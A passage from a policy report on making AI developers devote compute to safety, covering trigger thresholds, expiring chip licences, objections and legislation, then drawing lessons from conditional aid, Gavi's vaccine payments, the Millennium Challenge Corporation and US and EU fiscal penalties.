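In November 2026, a post on the web forum LessWrong called for developers to spend 25% of compute on safety once models reached a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. One advantage of this trigger is that anyone can look up the score. But a general score could miss a dangerous improvement in one ability, such as AI research, if progress elsewhere was slow. Developers would also have a reason to keep their best model's score just below 205.

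The Institute for Progress's "if-then" rule fits the danger better than a general score does, because its trigger is the risk from automated AI research itself. But *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, does not specify the threshold or the size of the shift in resources.

They are also not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They limit their immediate recommendations to steps that would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and that wouldn't disadvantage more careful companies. One of these is a transparency law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government would not learn from either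 requirement how a developer divides its compute, so a regulator relying on this bill would still have no figures to enforce a shift in resources.

The AI Futures Project worries about waiting until everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, because by then companies may have passed a more dangerous milestone or the government may have changed its mind. It recommends trying out a safety share of 5–20% now, partly to get the rules right before the stakes rise.

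Lifland adds that a threshold should restrict research as well as large training runs. Otherwise, a company waiting for permission to train could keep improving its algorithms, then make a sudden jump in capabilities once it got permission.

### Chips that need a new licence to keep working

Even a perfect audit can't force a company to obey a limit. One way to enforce the limit would be to build chips that run only while they hold a digital licence signed by a regulator. Each licence would expire after a set period, such as a month, or after a set number of operations. The regulator would not renew it for a developer that exceeded its cap or refused an audit.

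Chips with an expiring licence would stop working unless someone approved more time, so officials could cut off compute by doing nothing. When a cloud company or government threatens to take back compute, someone has to order the shutdown and defend it to an angry customer. Expiring licences should therefore raise *w*, the chance that the provider follows through, which was the weak point in many of the earlier cases. They would also reach companies such as Google that own their chips instead of renting them from a cloud company.

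It would do much less to raise *d*, the chance of detection. A simple licence controls whether a chip runs, but not whether it is used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The regulator would still need the compute accounts to decide whether to renew the licence.

No manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that work this way. Current data-centre chips can check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, which is part of what a licence would need. The lock would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip, plenty of money and a strong motive. The millions of chips already in use would stay unlocked unless someone found a way to modify them.

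Even supporters of very strict controls treat hardware checks on how chips are used as future work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development. The agreement would ban groups of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The coalition would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, while it developed tamper-resistant controls that could tell training from ordinary use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough for domestic rules, and sees hardware checks as more important for international agreements, where a government might help its own companies cheat.

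Licences also create a new danger, because whoever holds the signing key can shut down a company's chips. Anyone who stole the key could do the same, or keep forbidden chips running.

### What critics say about fixed shares

Customers would at first gain from a cap. In the example, their share of compute rises from 19% to 54%, which could mean lower prices and looser usage limits. But better models would arrive later, and in Gan's model of compute shares, such a delay can hurt customers more than a temporary cut in service. The developer would also have to find buyers for nearly three times as much computing, probably at lower prices. The AI Futures Project replies that the companies keep their revenue and the world gets more time to prepare, which is persuasive only to someone who thinks the risk is large.

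The usual political objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models, methods and leaks. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so they would slow down too. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

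If a cap puts American companies 12 months behind their full-speed schedule, and Chinese companies working alone would be 13 or 14 months behind it, the American lead is only a month or two, and it would be smaller if Chinese companies kept copying. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, while Scher and colleagues say about six months. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and that racing ahead doesn't help if Chinese spies can steal the resulting models.

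Washington can also slow China directly. In November the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more compute than a small cluster provides. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a fifth of its compute, but doubts whether the department will enforce the rule.

Antitrust law is a problem for developers that want to slow down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. AI companies could argue that a joint cap on capabilities R&D protects the public, but courts may not accept that. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety. However, a cap doesn't need an agreement between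 competitors, because a company can adopt one alone or Congress can impose one on everybody. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the federal government would set the limits, although it thinks agreements between companies might be enough for some limits. Such agreements would need careful legal advice or an exemption from Congress.

Some critics fear that a government would use its new powers to punish companies it dislikes, which is easy to imagine after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project considers this a strong argument for compute shares over risk ceilings, because every company gets the same percentage, whereas a biased risk assessment is hard to disprove. This argument is mostly right, but an official who wanted to hurt a company could still press its auditor to reclassify safety research as capabilities research.

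Perhaps the best technical objection to a constant share is that most of the slowdown comes early, when AI systems are weaker. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a real defect. It would rather have the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. One alternative is to let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In the project's modelling, this allows faster progress than the floors at first and slower progress later. A cap could also tighten as models improved, though this would bring back the problem of measuring their abilities. Starting the slowdown early would at least give auditors some practice.

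### What companies and legislators have done so far

No developer has publicly committed to a compute floor, a cap on capabilities R&D or regular VCAD reports, and no legislature has required any of these. The closest thing to a safety share in recent news is NVIDIA's promise to give British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. The August proposals would let a developer meet its floor by donating compute to outside safety groups, but NVIDIA has no floor to meet and can decide how much to give.

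Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes closer to these proposals but doesn't adopt them. Amodei asks Congress for laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and "pacing the frontier of AI". The last principle is his proposal to block models whose safety hasn't kept pace with their abilities, and it doesn't limit research compute. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

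The speed limit is closer to the AI Futures Project's rule on older models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has judged the model safe for internal use. Fourteen days is about a twentieth of the AI Futures Project's nine months. A wait that short gives researchers some time to examine a new model, but it would hardly slow a company that takes months to train the next one.

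Anthropic's delay to its next training run doesn't fix the split of compute between capabilities and safety either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time. A VCAD report would show how much of the delayed run's compute went to those projects and how much went to safety or customers.

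The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A reader's comment on its blog points out that no federal statute mentions compute allocation or limits on training. The president would probably have to rely on a broad reading of either the Defense Production Act or an emergency-powers law that the Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Companies would almost certainly sue.

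Some members of Congress want to go much further than a cap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Wiblin thinks an AI bill might well get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects the easiest wins to be measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft. It would be much harder to get both parties to support limits on how American companies use their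 own chips.

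## Conditional aid to poorer countries

Researchers can compare hundreds of programmes in which lenders and donors attached conditions to money for poorer countries, while nobody can yet measure the effects of a cap on research compute.

### Loans in exchange for reform

Until about 1980 the World Bank mostly lent money for projects such as roads and dams. Many development economists came to think that bad policies held poor countries back more than a shortage of money did. In February 1980 the bank's board approved a new kind of lending, called structural adjustment lending, for governments that promised to change their economic policies in return. These changes included measures such as cutting the budget deficit, lowering tariffs or selling state companies. The bank usually paid out the loans in installments, called tranches.

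*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) studied about 220 World Bank adjustment programmes in 67 countries. Its measure of success came from the Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the board instead of to the managers who make the loans. After each loan ended, the department's evaluators judged whether the reform had really happened, for example whether trade had become freer, rather than only counting how many conditions the government had met. They rated 36% of the programmes as failures.

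These ratings were subjective, but they matched what happened to the economies. Three years after a programme closed, inflation had fallen by about 33 percentage points more in countries with successful programmes than in countries with failed ones.

For 182 of the loans, Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data on the government and on the bank's own work:

| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
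| Government came to power in an election | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff time spent preparing the loan | 141 weeks | 128 weeks |
| Staff time spent supervising it | 69 weeks | 101 weeks |

Almost identical loans went to very different governments. In Dollar and Svensson's model, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of carrying out its reform, compared with 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic divisions lowered the odds.

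These political factors alone predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, only a modest improvement on the accuracy of about 64% from predicting success every time.

The bank sent more staff when a loan was going badly, so the extra supervision of failed programmes doesn't mean that supervision did harm. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson looked at differences in staff time that came from things like a country's region or population, which didn't seem to affect success directly. After this correction, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect on success.

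The correction also made the estimates much less precise. The margin of error for preparation time includes the helpful effect that Dollar and Svensson found before the correction. They did not apply the same correction to the number of conditions, so if the bank set more conditions for governments it distrusted, the averages could hide a real benefit from those conditions. The study is therefore good evidence that extra effort by the lender did not rescue many programmes, but weaker evidence that it never helped.

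The data also can't show whether the loans caused reform, because every programme in the data had one. A government that already wants to reform may use a loan's conditions to commit itself to reform, since it can tell domestic opponents that backing out would cost money. Dollar and Svensson thought this was the best argument for such loans. They advised donors to rely on what this report calls the selection effect, by finding governments that wanted to reform rather than trying to create them.

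The World Bank often kept lending to governments that did not meet its conditions. It approved four adjustment loans to Zambia in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total, and cancelled less than 2% of the money, although evaluators later rated three of the four as failures. Pakistan received 22 adjustment loans between 1970 and 1997. All of them required the government to reduce its budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at about 7% of national income.

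### When conditions did change policy

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, has a similar record. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011) reviewed the research and found little sign that IMF conditions made programmes succeed. The fund often granted waivers to governments that missed their targets. According to work by Randall Stone cited in the review, it also punished countries less if they were important to the United States. The fund added more and more conditions in the 1980s and 1990s, and compliance seems to have got worse. When it later tried to cut the number, compliance did not clearly improve.

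But averages across whole programmes can hide the effect of a particular condition. In 2019 the political scientists Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway compared IMF loans that required governments to reform the public sector with loans that did not. The condition led governments to spend significantly less on public employees' pay, but spending later rose again under pressure from voters and unions at home.

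Donors have also had some success with political demands. In November 1991 Kenya's main donors jointly withheld new aid and called for reform. The next month President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties. Donors froze aid to Malawi in 1992. Its voters chose multiparty democracy in a referendum in 1993, and its long-serving ruler, Hastings Banda, lost the election that followed. Protesters in both countries were demanding the same changes, so the donors don't deserve all the credit. But the donors improved their chances by acting together, which left the governments with few other places to borrow, and by asking for something anybody could check. Moi won the next two elections against a divided opposition, so legalising parties did not bring the change of government many of his critics had hoped for.

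### Why donors pay anyway

Kenya agreed to agricultural reform four times in 15 years and, as Öhler and colleagues recount, backed out each time after receiving the money. The World Bank found in 1992 that borrowers were meeting about half of its conditions, yet it was releasing nearly all of its loans.

*Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work* (Svensson, 2003) used data from about 200 adjustment programmes and found no relationship between how hard a government tried to reform and how much of the promised money it received. In the decision rule, *w* was so low that better detection would have made little difference.

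He put much of the blame on how donors budget. A donor usually commits a sum to each country in advance and decides later whether to pay it out. The official in charge of, say, Zambia then has no other use for Zambia's money. If she withholds it, her department has to explain an unspent budget and may get less next year. She will probably have left the job by the time an evaluator reports that she paid for a reform that never happened.

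*The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) gives some evidence from Sida, the Swedish aid agency. Only 2% of the staff interviewed for one study said promotion depended on how well past projects had worked. In many of the agency's country departments, as much as 40% of the year's spending took place in the last two months, and some division chiefs came up with their own projects to use up what was left. Voters in the donor country can see the size of the aid budget but not whether a clinic in Tanzania is any good, so politicians who want to look generous point to the budget.

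Officials may also pay because they care about the people who would suffer if they didn't. When a government breaks its promises, cutting its aid may do the most harm to poor families who weren't responsible for its decisions. Recipient governments can anticipate this. Svensson points out that if donors send more money where there is more poverty, a government that reduces poverty can expect less aid, which weakens its incentive to do so.

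Companies add to the pressure to release aid. Ravi Kanbur, who represented the World Bank in Ghana in the early 1990s, later described a steady stream of business people asking him to release an installment of aid with little regard for its conditions. Some had contracts with the government, which would pay them late if the bank withheld the money.

Svensson's remedy is to make recipients compete for a shared budget. Suppose a donor has $200 million for two countries. Normally it would commit $100 million to each, and any money it withheld from one would go unspent. If it instead committed the $200 million to the pair and divided it later according to their progress, it could give $150 million to the country that had reformed and $50 million to the one that had not. The donor could then withhold money from one country without leaving it unspent, and would have good reason to, because the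 money would probably do more good in the other.

Competition also helps the donor judge effort. If a drought hits both countries and both miss their targets for tax revenue, the drought is probably to blame. If only one misses, the drought is a less likely explanation.

The scheme has problems, some of which Svensson discusses. Recipients could agree not to try. Finance ministers would find it harder to plan, although the donor could limit this by putting only part of its money into the pot. The donor's country staff would lose power over their budgets and might resist. If domestic politics decides whether a government reforms, as Dollar and Svensson found, competition might produce little extra reform, but it would still direct money to the countries that could use it best.

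Svensson's scheme also doesn't help if every recipient performs badly. The donor still wants to spend all the money, so it rewards the government that performs least badly. To avoid that, the donor would need to set a minimum standard and have another use for the money if no government met it.

### Reform in form only

A government can satisfy a donor, without refusing anything or lying, by making reforms that change little in practice. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments adopting the laws, agencies and procedures of a well-run state without gaining the ability to do what those institutions are for. The term comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes scare off predators because they have the same coloured bands as venomous ones. Similarly, a government may get loans and praise for an impressive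 new procurement law even if its officials still give contracts to their friends.

With donors' encouragement, Uganda set up an anti-corruption court and passed strong laws on officials' conduct, bribery and the protection of whistleblowers. Around 2009 Global Integrity, a group that compares countries' laws with their practice, gave Uganda's legal framework nearly full marks but found one of the widest gaps anywhere between the laws and their enforcement. In 2012 auditors discovered that officials in the prime minister's office had stolen $12.7 million of donors' money, and several European governments suspended aid. The next year Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Yale Law School reported that junior officials went to prison while cases against powerful ones tended to stall or collapse.

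This is a form of paper compliance, but not necessarily a cynical one, since the officials who drafted the laws may have believed in them. A good law is sometimes the first step towards enforcement, but a donor can't tell from reading it whether it will be enforced. Donors also encourage form over substance by asking for so much paperwork. Tanzania's government at one time had to prepare about 2,000 reports a year for donors and receive more than 1,000 donor delegations.

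In the late 1990s the World Bank and the IMF began requiring poor countries to write their own strategies for reducing poverty before they could get debt relief and cheap loans. They expected governments to be more committed to plans of their own. A 2004 World Bank evaluation, which Svensson cites, found that countries had concentrated more on completing the documents, which gave them access to money, than on improving how they governed.

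A donor can sometimes find out what is really happening by checking with the final recipients of the money. In the mid-1990s, Uganda's ministry was paying out grants for primary schools on schedule, according to the central budget, but enrolment was not rising. Svensson and Ritva Reinikka surveyed 250 schools and compared their records with the ministry's. On average, the schools had received only 13% of the money, and local officials and politicians had captured most of the rest. The ministry's figures accurately recorded what it had sent but were a very bad measure of what the schools received.

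### Twenty dollars for each extra vaccinated child

If promises and laws are poor evidence of change, a donor could pay for results instead. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy and deliver vaccines, did this through a scheme called immunisation services support. After providing some start-up money, it paid a country $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The government could spend the reward much as it liked.

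The countries produced the count themselves. Nurses recorded doses, and districts and then the health ministry added up the totals. Gavi hired auditors to check whether the figures matched from one level to the next, but such an audit can't catch a dose that a nurse recorded and never gave.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008), by Stephen Lim and colleagues, compared the official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers look at children's vaccination cards or ask their mothers. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) gives the results for the countries in the scheme:

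| | Countries' reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children immunised | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Payments | $290 million (paid) | $150 million (due at $20 a child) |

On these figures, Gavi had overpaid by $140 million, nearly half of what it spent on the scheme. The surveys have a margin of error, so the amount due could have been from $115 million to $184 million. Even at the top of that range, Gavi would have overpaid by more than $100 million.

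Because Gavi paid only for additional children, a country that had always overcounted by the same proportion would have gained little. Suppose a country immunises 500,000 children at baseline and 600,000 later, entitling it to $2 million. If it overcounts by 10% both times, it reports an increase from 550,000 to 660,000 and receives $2.2 million. If its overcount grows from 10% to 30%, it reports an increase from 550,000 to 780,000 and receives $4.6 million. Overcounting must therefore have worsened after the baseline to produce an overpayment as large as the one Lim and colleagues found.

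Lim said that the gaps started to widen when Gavi's funding began. He gave some innocent explanations, such as incomplete records, but also mentioned pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. In a commentary quoted in HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*, David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive".

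Surveys can be wrong too, since a mother may have lost her child's vaccination card and forgotten how many injections the child had. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two Nigerian surveys, a year apart, that put coverage at 68% and 45%. Two surveys of Pakistan used for the same year's estimate gave 65% and 81%. Such large disagreements make a survey a risky basis for paying any single country, though errors in both directions should partly cancel out over dozens of countries.

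The discrepancy also isn't limited to one reward scheme. Pond, Bekele and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, found that Ethiopian clinics had reported coverage above 95% since 2015, while surveys for years in that period found 53% and 61%. They traced similar discrepancies back 20 years. So some of the overcounting that Gavi paid for would probably have happened without the $20.

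Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008, after the study came out, but by April 2009 it had decided to resume them. The researchers said Gavi had not addressed their main finding, according to Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009). Gavi replied that the study had found no misuse of funds, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, stood by their own coverage estimates. Gavi's *Immunisation services support (ISS) update* explained that it had deliberately used the countries' own data to strengthen their record-keeping instead of building a parallel system. This is a reasonable aim, but paying countries according to their own records gives them a reason to inflate the figures.

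Gavi later replaced the scheme with performance payments inside its broader grants for health systems. It based these payments on WHO and UNICEF estimates, which take surveys into account, rather than on countries' reports alone, so a health ministry could no longer raise its payment simply by reporting a higher number.

Even by Lim and colleagues' figures, 7.4 million more children were immunised, so the bad counts do not mean that no children benefited. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (2019) used household surveys to check its results and estimated that vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose by about 8 percentage points in Gavi-eligible countries. But Gavi also supplied vaccines and other support, so the $20 reward may have contributed little to the increase.

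### Qualifying before the money arrives

The United States tried another approach, requiring countries to govern better before they could apply for money. In 2002 President George W. Bush announced what became the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an aid agency that began work in 2004. The MCC published a scorecard for each poor country with 16 indicators, such as civil liberties, health spending and inflation, all drawn from outside sources. To qualify, a country had to score above the median of its income group on at least half the indicators in each of three categories. It also had to beat the median on control of corruption.

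An eligible country could sign a "compact", a grant lasting several years. The MCC had signed 20 by early 2010. The average compact was worth 6% of the recipient's annual national income, and Lesotho's was worth 23%. The MCC's board had some discretion, but the rules left much less room than usual for officials to reward a friendly government that had done nothing to earn it.

Öhler and colleagues tested whether countries fought corruption to qualify. They reasoned that countries just below the median had the most to gain because they could pass with modest effort, while countries far below had little hope of passing and those above had already passed. They therefore compared 14 countries in the second-lowest quarter with 48 others, using a World Bank corruption index that runs from −2.5 to +2.5, with higher scores meaning less corruption. The table shows the average change in each period.

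| Period | Just below the median | All others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002, before the MCC | −0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| 2002–2004 | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| 2004–2006 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 2006–2008 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

They estimate the MCC's effect by subtracting the difference before the announcement from the difference in a later period. Allowing for rounding, the effect was 0.27 in 2002–2004, before the agency had paid anybody, and fell to 0.20 in 2004–2006 and 0.14 in 2006–2008.

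They blame the fading on the MCC's failure to deliver aid as promised. Bush had promised $5 billion a year, but the agency's 2010 budget was $1.1 billion. The first compact did not take effect until July 2005, and money flowed slowly after that. Governments had less reason to make an effort for a reward that was smaller and later than advertised.

The effect may have faded even faster than these estimates suggest. In 2006–2008 the countries just below the median did no better than the rest. The whole 0.14 comes from how badly they had done in 2000–2002, before the MCC existed. Öhler and colleagues grouped countries by their 2002 scores, so a country that had a bad couple of years was more likely to land just below the median, and such countries often recover by themselves. The researchers checked for this by pretending that the MCC had been announced in 2000 and found no effect, which is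 reassuring but not conclusive.

The Solomon Islands also had a big influence on the results. Its score fell by 0.74 between 1998 and 2002 and then rose by 1.07 by 2006. Without it, the estimated effect over the longer period from 1998 to 2006 falls from 0.36 to 0.24 and is only marginally significant. The country had been in an armed conflict, and in 2003 an Australian-led force arrived to restore order and help run the government. The intervention is a much more likely reason for the recovery than the prospect of American aid.

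An earlier study (Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc, 2006) found that candidate countries improved their indicators by 25% more than other countries after the MCC's announcement, but found no such effect on corruption. Together, the two studies make it likely that some governments responded to the scorecard, at least at first, but the size of the response is very uncertain.

Countries in the lowest quarter did not clearly respond. One comparison showed a marginal effect, but it disappeared when Öhler and colleagues left out Georgia, which had a revolution in 2003 and a new government that attacked corruption. Countries just above the median did not seem to work harder to keep their places either. The MCC rarely suspended a country once it had qualified (Yemen, in 2005, was an early exception), so these countries may have concluded that their places were safe.

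Countries hoping to join the European Union have faced a much longer list of requirements, which researchers generally think worked well. Candidates had to meet them before joining, and membership was worth far more than an MCC grant. Getting governments to keep following the rules after they join has been harder, and the EU has frozen funds for some members.

In April 2025, as part of the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid, officials moved to close most of the MCC's programmes and dismiss most of its staff. The agency survived with fewer projects, including one to build power lines in Nepal. Several countries that had met the standards and signed agreements lost money for reasons unrelated to their scores. A finance minister deciding whether to spend years improving their country's scores would now have to consider whether the agency will still exist by then.

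### What carries over to AI developers

Like the aid official in charge of Zambia's budget, a cloud company that has built a data centre for one developer has little reason to withhold the chips if the developer misses a safety milestone, because it has no other use for them. It could withhold them more easily if another developer was ready to rent them on the same terms. The MCC's experience suggests that a milestone will most influence developers that are slightly short of it, and will have little effect on those that have already passed it or have no hope of reaching it. If a provider releases chips according to a developer's own count of its safety work, the developer will probably report more work, whether or not it has done more.

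The comparison is weaker in other ways. A company can tighten its security in months without winning an election, while a government may need years to reform its courts. Withholding chips from a rich company also does not leave children without clinics, so a provider has less reason to relent. However, having recipients compete for a shared pool works less well with three or four frontier developers than with dozens of countries. The developers could more easily agree to do the minimum, and giving extra compute to the winner could help it build a more dangerous model. AI safety also has nothing like a household survey, in which an interviewer can check a ministry's figures by visiting a village and asking to see a child's vaccination card.

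## Fiscal penalties on governments

The US federal government and the European Union also attach conditions to the money they give to states and countries, which are much richer than most aid recipients. Some of these conditions are far easier to check than a count of vaccinated children. One of the simplest concerned the minimum age for buying alcohol in the US.

### A drinking age of 21

American states set their own drinking ages, and 30 of them lowered theirs in the early 1970s. Studies then linked the change to more road deaths. In July 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed a law meant to raise the age again. From October 1986, a state that let people under 21 buy alcohol would lose 5% of its federal highway construction money in the first year and 10% in the second. Congress later made the penalty permanent.

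According to the dates in Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009), 19 states had a drinking age of 21 before July 1984, and Rhode Island adopted one that month. Another 23 had followed by the end of October 1986, eight of them in the final two months. The other seven missed the deadline, but the last of them, Wyoming, complied in July 1988.

The federal threat probably led some states to raise their drinking ages when they otherwise would not have. Seven states had raised theirs between 1978 and early 1984 without such a threat, so others might eventually have done the same, but the rush before the deadline suggests that the money influenced them. Some states were also openly reluctant. Texas and Kansas allowed the lower drinking age to return if the federal penalty expired, and seven states, including Texas, provided for repeal if the courts struck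 the penalty down.

Louisiana formally complied with the federal law in 1987 by banning people under 21 from buying alcohol, but it let bars keep selling to customers aged 18 to 20 until 1995.

### Did the pressured states save lives?

The federal road-safety agency estimated that a drinking age of 21 had saved 21,887 lives by 2002. Miron and Tetelbaum questioned this estimate by comparing states' traffic deaths from 1976 to 2005, adjusting for seat-belt laws, beer taxes, miles driven and other differences. Across all states, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8% fewer deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds. Among states that adopted it after 1984, the reduction was less than 1%.

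The benefit therefore seems to come from states that acted before the federal government got involved. Those states may have had stronger local campaigns against drunk driving, or enforced the law more strictly. In those states, deaths were about 17% lower in the year of the change but not clearly lower one or two years later.

The comparison is uncertain because the margin of error for the states that raised their drinking age after 1984 runs from an 8% fall in deaths to a rise of about 6%, so those states could have had the full benefit. The method may also miss some of the benefit, because a late state's new law could save lives in the state next door. Other research found more deaths where teenagers lived close to a place with a lower drinking age, presumably because they drove there to drink.

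Other economists have found larger effects. Thomas Dee, whose 1999 study Miron and Tetelbaum extended, put the reduction at 9% or more. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared people just under and just over 21 and found that drinking jumps and deaths rise by about 9% at that age. Miron and Tetelbaum reply that the same jump might occur at whatever age people gained access to alcohol, in which case a higher drinking age would postpone some deaths instead of preventing them.

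The highway funding penalty clearly changed state laws, but nobody has settled whether it reduced deaths in the states that had resisted. A federal official could check a state's law by reading it, and the money did not depend on how well the police enforced that law.

### What happened when Congress dropped a penalty

Congress had already used highway money to press states to require motorcycle helmets. From 1967, states without a helmet law for all riders risked losing up to 10% of their federal highway construction money. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*, count 22 states with such laws by the end of 1967 and 47 by 1975.

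When the Transportation Department moved to penalise the last three states, Congress took away its power to do so in 1976. By 1979, 27 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to riders under 18, according to TR News, a transport research magazine. Annual motorcycle deaths rose from 3,312 to 4,850 over the same period. More people may also have been riding, so the weaker laws don't necessarily account for the whole increase.

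In 1991 Congress tried again with grants and a milder sanction, then dropped those too in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* notes that the number of states with universal helmet laws fell after each repeal. Arkansas and Texas loosened their laws in 1997, and within a year helmet use dropped from 97% to 52% in Arkansas and to 66% in Texas. The laws had therefore changed what riders did, but many riders stopped wearing helmets once they were allowed to.

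About 20 states kept their helmet laws after 1976, although almost none had required helmets a decade earlier, so a temporary penalty can have some lasting effect. But the number has gradually fallen since, and Pluribus News counted only 17 states and Washington, D.C., after Nebraska weakened its law.

By contrast, the drinking-age penalty is still in force, now at 8%, and every state still has a drinking age of 21. The two laws also differ in the opposition they faced. Helmet laws annoyed adult motorcyclists, who organised against them for years, while people affected by the drinking age stop caring about it at 21. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that a safeguard will remain once the condition that produced it ends.

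### How much pressure the Constitution allows

South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, argued that the drinking-age penalty was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). It said Congress may attach conditions to money it gives the states if the spending serves the general welfare and the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and don't require anything unconstitutional. The pressure also must not amount to compulsion, and the Court thought the highway penalty was too small to compel states.

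The Supreme Court first found a federal funding condition too coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it received for existing patients, a threat Chief Justice John Roberts called "a gun to the head". Seven justices ruled that Congress could withhold the new money from states that refused but could not threaten their existing funding.

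Roberts noted that South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget, whereas losing Medicaid funding would have cost a typical state more than 10%. The Court did not say where between those figures persuasion turns into compulsion.

After the ruling, states could refuse the offer without losing the funding they already had. The federal government paid at least 90% of the cost of expanding Medicaid, but only about half the states had joined by early 2014, and ten were still refusing at the end of 2023. By contrast, all the states had accepted the drinking age within four years, for much less money.

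This limit protects only states, so an AI developer couldn't use it to challenge a condition on its chips. It does affect AI policy indirectly, because politicians have tried to use federal money to deter state AI laws. In 2025 a Senate proposal would have offered states part of a $500 million fund if they stopped regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump ordered officials to deny some broadband money to states with AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome.

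### Europe's deficit limit

European Union countries agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's annual output. Countries that share the euro can face fines. Under the rules in force in 2016, it took several steps to reach one:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reported on a deficit above 3%, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decided whether it was excessive.
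2. The Council gave the country a deadline for reducing it.
3. If the country missed its targets, the Council decided whether it had taken "effective action".
4. If it had not, the Commission proposed a fine of 0.2% of GDP. It could reduce or cancel the fine if the country gave good reasons.
5. The fine took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days.

The last step was introduced in 2011 and was meant to stop governments from protecting one another. Before that, ministers had to vote for a penalty, and in 2003 they refused to move the procedure forward against France and Germany.

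Spain ran a deficit of 5.1% of GDP in 2015 against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal missed its deadline for getting its deficit below 3%. In July 2016 the EU Council found that neither had taken effective action. The fines could have reached about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the Commission proposed zero for both, and ministers agreed.

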